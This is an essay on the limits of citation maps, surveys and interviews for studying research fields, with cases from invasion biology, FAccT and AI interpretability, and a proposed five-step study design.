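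When a citation is missing altogether, the author may have invented the method independently, learned it from a tutorial that credited someone else, or known the earlier paper and left it out. The reference list looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A survey article might help an author who reinvented the method, while one who learned it from a tutorial needs the tutorial corrected. An interviewer could tell these two cases apart by asking where the author first came across the method, but few people would admit to leaving out a citation deliberately.

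Keyword counts are even less reliable here, because "mechanistic" has several meanings. It can refer to causal explanations of how a model turns input into output, any study of a model's internals, work by people from the newer community, or interpretability research in general. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that language researchers have increasingly adopted the label, and point to the students, grants and attention it attracts. A search for the term could therefore appear to show the newer group growing, or the two groups converging, when the older group had only renamed its work.

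The history can't settle how separate the groups are either, because Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a group partly by the lead authors' professional networks. That is reasonable in a history, but using those labels to measure homophily would count the same connections twice. Labels based on where each author first published on interpretability would be less circular.

### Do experts recognise the maps?

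The most detailed checks of a citation map come from invasion biology, the study of species that spread outside their native range. In *How to interpret algorithmically constructed topical structures of research specialties?*, Held and Velden (2019) started with search terms that researchers in the field had drawn up and ended up with 25,680 papers joined by 229,572 citation links. They clustered this network by itself, then looked up the same papers on a map that divides more than 20 million publications from all of science into 4,047 clusters.

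On the map of all science, only one cluster was more than half invasion biology. That cluster and three others held about a third of the field's papers, and the rest were scattered across hundreds of clusters that were each less than 10% invasion biology. Someone who picked one cluster from this map to find the field would have missed most of it.

Both maps had a large cluster on invasive plants, with almost 25% of the papers. This agrees with experts, who had written that observational studies of land plants dominate the field. But this is an easy test, because a crude word count might have shown the same thing.

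Held and Velden extended the work in *How to interpret algorithmically constructed topical structures of scientific fields?* (2022). Rafols reports in *Towards multiple ontologies in science mapping* (2025) that they found most clusters corresponded to what people studied, such as crustaceans, ladybirds or ships' ballast water, and only a few to a theoretical problem. They noted that a map organised by method would instead separate field observations from experiments and policy studies. They concluded that maps of all science are "likely not adequate to capture all specialties".

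The same tendency appears in biomedical research. *Which topics are best represented by science maps?* (2024) compared clusters of papers with medical subject headings. Organisms were among the best-matched categories and scientific disciplines among the worst, whether the clusters came from citations or from text. Scientists' citation patterns were "only weakly related" to how they define fields.

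This makes AI safety and AI ethics hard to find on a citation map, because a shared concern defines each field. If AI papers cluster as biomedical papers do, they will group around language models, face recognition or recommender systems. Safety papers could then be spread across dozens of clusters, even if all their authors knew each other.

Rafols ran into the problem in a project on mental health. Some clusters covered disorders such as autism, others covered social conditions such as school bullying, and others covered methods such as brain imaging. Even the 380 most relevant clusters left out about a fifth of the papers. The map was still useful for comparing funders. It showed, for example, that the European Research Council favoured brain mapping while the Swedish health council favoured public health.

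Experts can rationalise a poor map as easily as a poor topic. Diana Hicks, whom Rafols quotes, compared this to the way people recognise themselves in a horoscope. Leydesdorff warned that other experts condemn maps "out of hand".

Experts may also have no shared picture of their field to compare a map with. In a dissertation on invasion biology, Enders surveyed researchers about how the field's hypotheses relate to each other and found that they had "no consistent idea of their research field". Co-citation data on the same hypotheses produced two clear maps. The citations may contain an order that no single expert can see, but a clustering program can also produce clear groups from noise.

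In a later attempt, *A conceptual map of invasion biology*, Enders et al. (2020) had experts work towards a consensus. The resulting network has 77 links between hypotheses that support each other and six between hypotheses that conflict. It records what experts can agree on after discussion, which may be tidier than what they thought beforehand.

### What a survey added to four years of FAccT

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) used both maps and a survey to study the AI ethics conference FAccT. They coded the conference's 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 by hand, fitted an LDA model with 22 topics, and searched for communities in the citation network. They also emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, 60 of whom answered the survey. The results describe the conference before ChatGPT was released.

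The methods agreed on the main theme. Hand coding identified fairness as a topic in 69% of the papers, and four LDA topics were about fairness. Fairness and machine learning together dominated one of the largest citation communities. Some survey respondents likewise complained that the conference paid too much attention to machine learning. This agreement is reassuring because each method has different faults. For instance, the most prominent LDA topic consisted of words such as "may" and "possibly", and both citation databases were incomplete.

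Only the survey showed how people at FAccT felt about each other. Respondents rated the conference 3.95 out of 5 on average for exposing its members to ideas from other disciplines. But in their written answers they described a sharp divide between engineers, social scientists and activists. One had heard people speak "with true disdain towards engineers". Another asked whether the community wanted to do things or to complain about them.

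A citation network doesn't show whether researchers agree with the work they cite, since a critical citation forms the same link as an approving one. In a study of AI safety and AI ethics, an engineer who removes bias from hiring software and a critic who thinks such software shouldn't exist would both count as ethics researchers. The engineer could disagree more with the critic than with a safety researcher.

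The survey can't show how common these feelings were. Only 6.5% of the people contacted replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The mailing list also missed many attendees and people whose papers had been rejected. Laufer and colleagues disclose that most of them were involved with FAccT and that concern about its lack of diversity had motivated the study.

### A genealogy of AI safety

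In July 2026 a forum user posted a genealogy of AI safety with 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, publications and the founding of organisations. The user sorted the events into 18 research directions, gave a source for each one, and estimated scientific attention by counting arXiv papers that match search terms.

Combining the sources prevents some mistakes, such as concluding that research on reward modelling ended in 2017, the year of its last recorded event. Reward modelling trains a system to predict what people prefer. arXiv papers on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because developers had made these methods a standard part of training language models.

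The event counts are much less reliable. The compiler warns that they reflect how thoroughly each period was searched, and recent years received far more attention. Yet one of the headline findings, that a record 24 organisations started in 2024, is an event count. The fall to seven in 2025 could be real, or the sources could be less complete for that year. Claims about the early period rest on very few events. The genealogy reports that foundations and strategy made up 67% of the field's events up to 2013, but there were only nine.

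The finding about interpretability depends on which funding is counted. The genealogy lists only $1.04 million in grants for interpretability and finds about 37 times as many papers as that sum would predict. It leaves out a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability company, because investors expect a return. Including that investment, with everything else unchanged, would lower the ratio from 37 to about 0.75 (36.9 × 1.04/51.04), so there would be fewer papers than the money predicts. The genealogy also leaves out salaries at AI companies. Even the grant total looks low, since Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism had given millions for mechanistic interpretability by 2024.

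The genealogy also follows one community's version of history. It dates the start of mechanistic interpretability to Olah's 2020 posts and has no branch for the older work in natural language processing. But its search terms for counting papers include "probing", a term researchers in that older group were using years earlier, so some of the papers that seem to descend from the 2020 posts may come from the older work instead. Dates can show which work came first, but showing that one work descends from another takes citations or testimony. The genealogy would be most useful for deciding whom to interview.

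### A design that combines both

A small team could combine the two kinds of evidence in five steps. Interpretability would be a good first case, because the dispute is specific and many of the people involved are still active.

1. **State what separation means.** In seminar slides on measurement, Gläser (2024) advises against turning a one-sentence definition directly into a number. Researchers should first work out what they would expect to observe if the concept applied. For interpretability, "siloed" could mean that mechanistic researchers cite older papers on their own methods less often than a stated null model predicts. The team should write down in advance which result would count against this.

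2. **Fix several corpora before looking at any results.** One could contain conference papers, a second could add preprints, and a third could add forum posts. Posts often have no reference list, so the team would have to count their hyperlinks as citations.

3. **Report every reasonable combination.** Three corpora, three definitions of "mechanistic" and two ways of labelling authors give 18 results. If the gap appears in 17 of them, it doesn't depend on one choice. If it disappears whenever the corpus includes forum posts, the gap was mainly in the database. The team doesn't have to declare one result correct. Velden and colleagues compared their astronomy maps without a correct answer because they assumed that several perspectives could be equally valid.

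4. **Match the null model to the labels.** If authors get their label from their first interpretability publication, the team should leave out the links that this publication created. It could then shuffle the labels among people who entered the field in the same year and use similar methods.

5. **Interview connected and unconnected authors.** The team could choose 20 people who have worked with both groups and 20 who have worked with only one, matched by subject and career stage. Talking only to the first 20 would be misleading. Suppose 18 of them say that they met their collaborators at a workshop. That sounds like a good reason to fund workshops, unless 17 of the unconnected authors went to the same ones.

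The interviewers should ask all 40 experts how they learned their methods and how they would divide the field before showing them any map. They could then show the real map alongside one with the papers shuffled between clusters, without saying which is which. If the experts find sensible explanations for both, their approval of the real map is very weak evidence that it is accurate.
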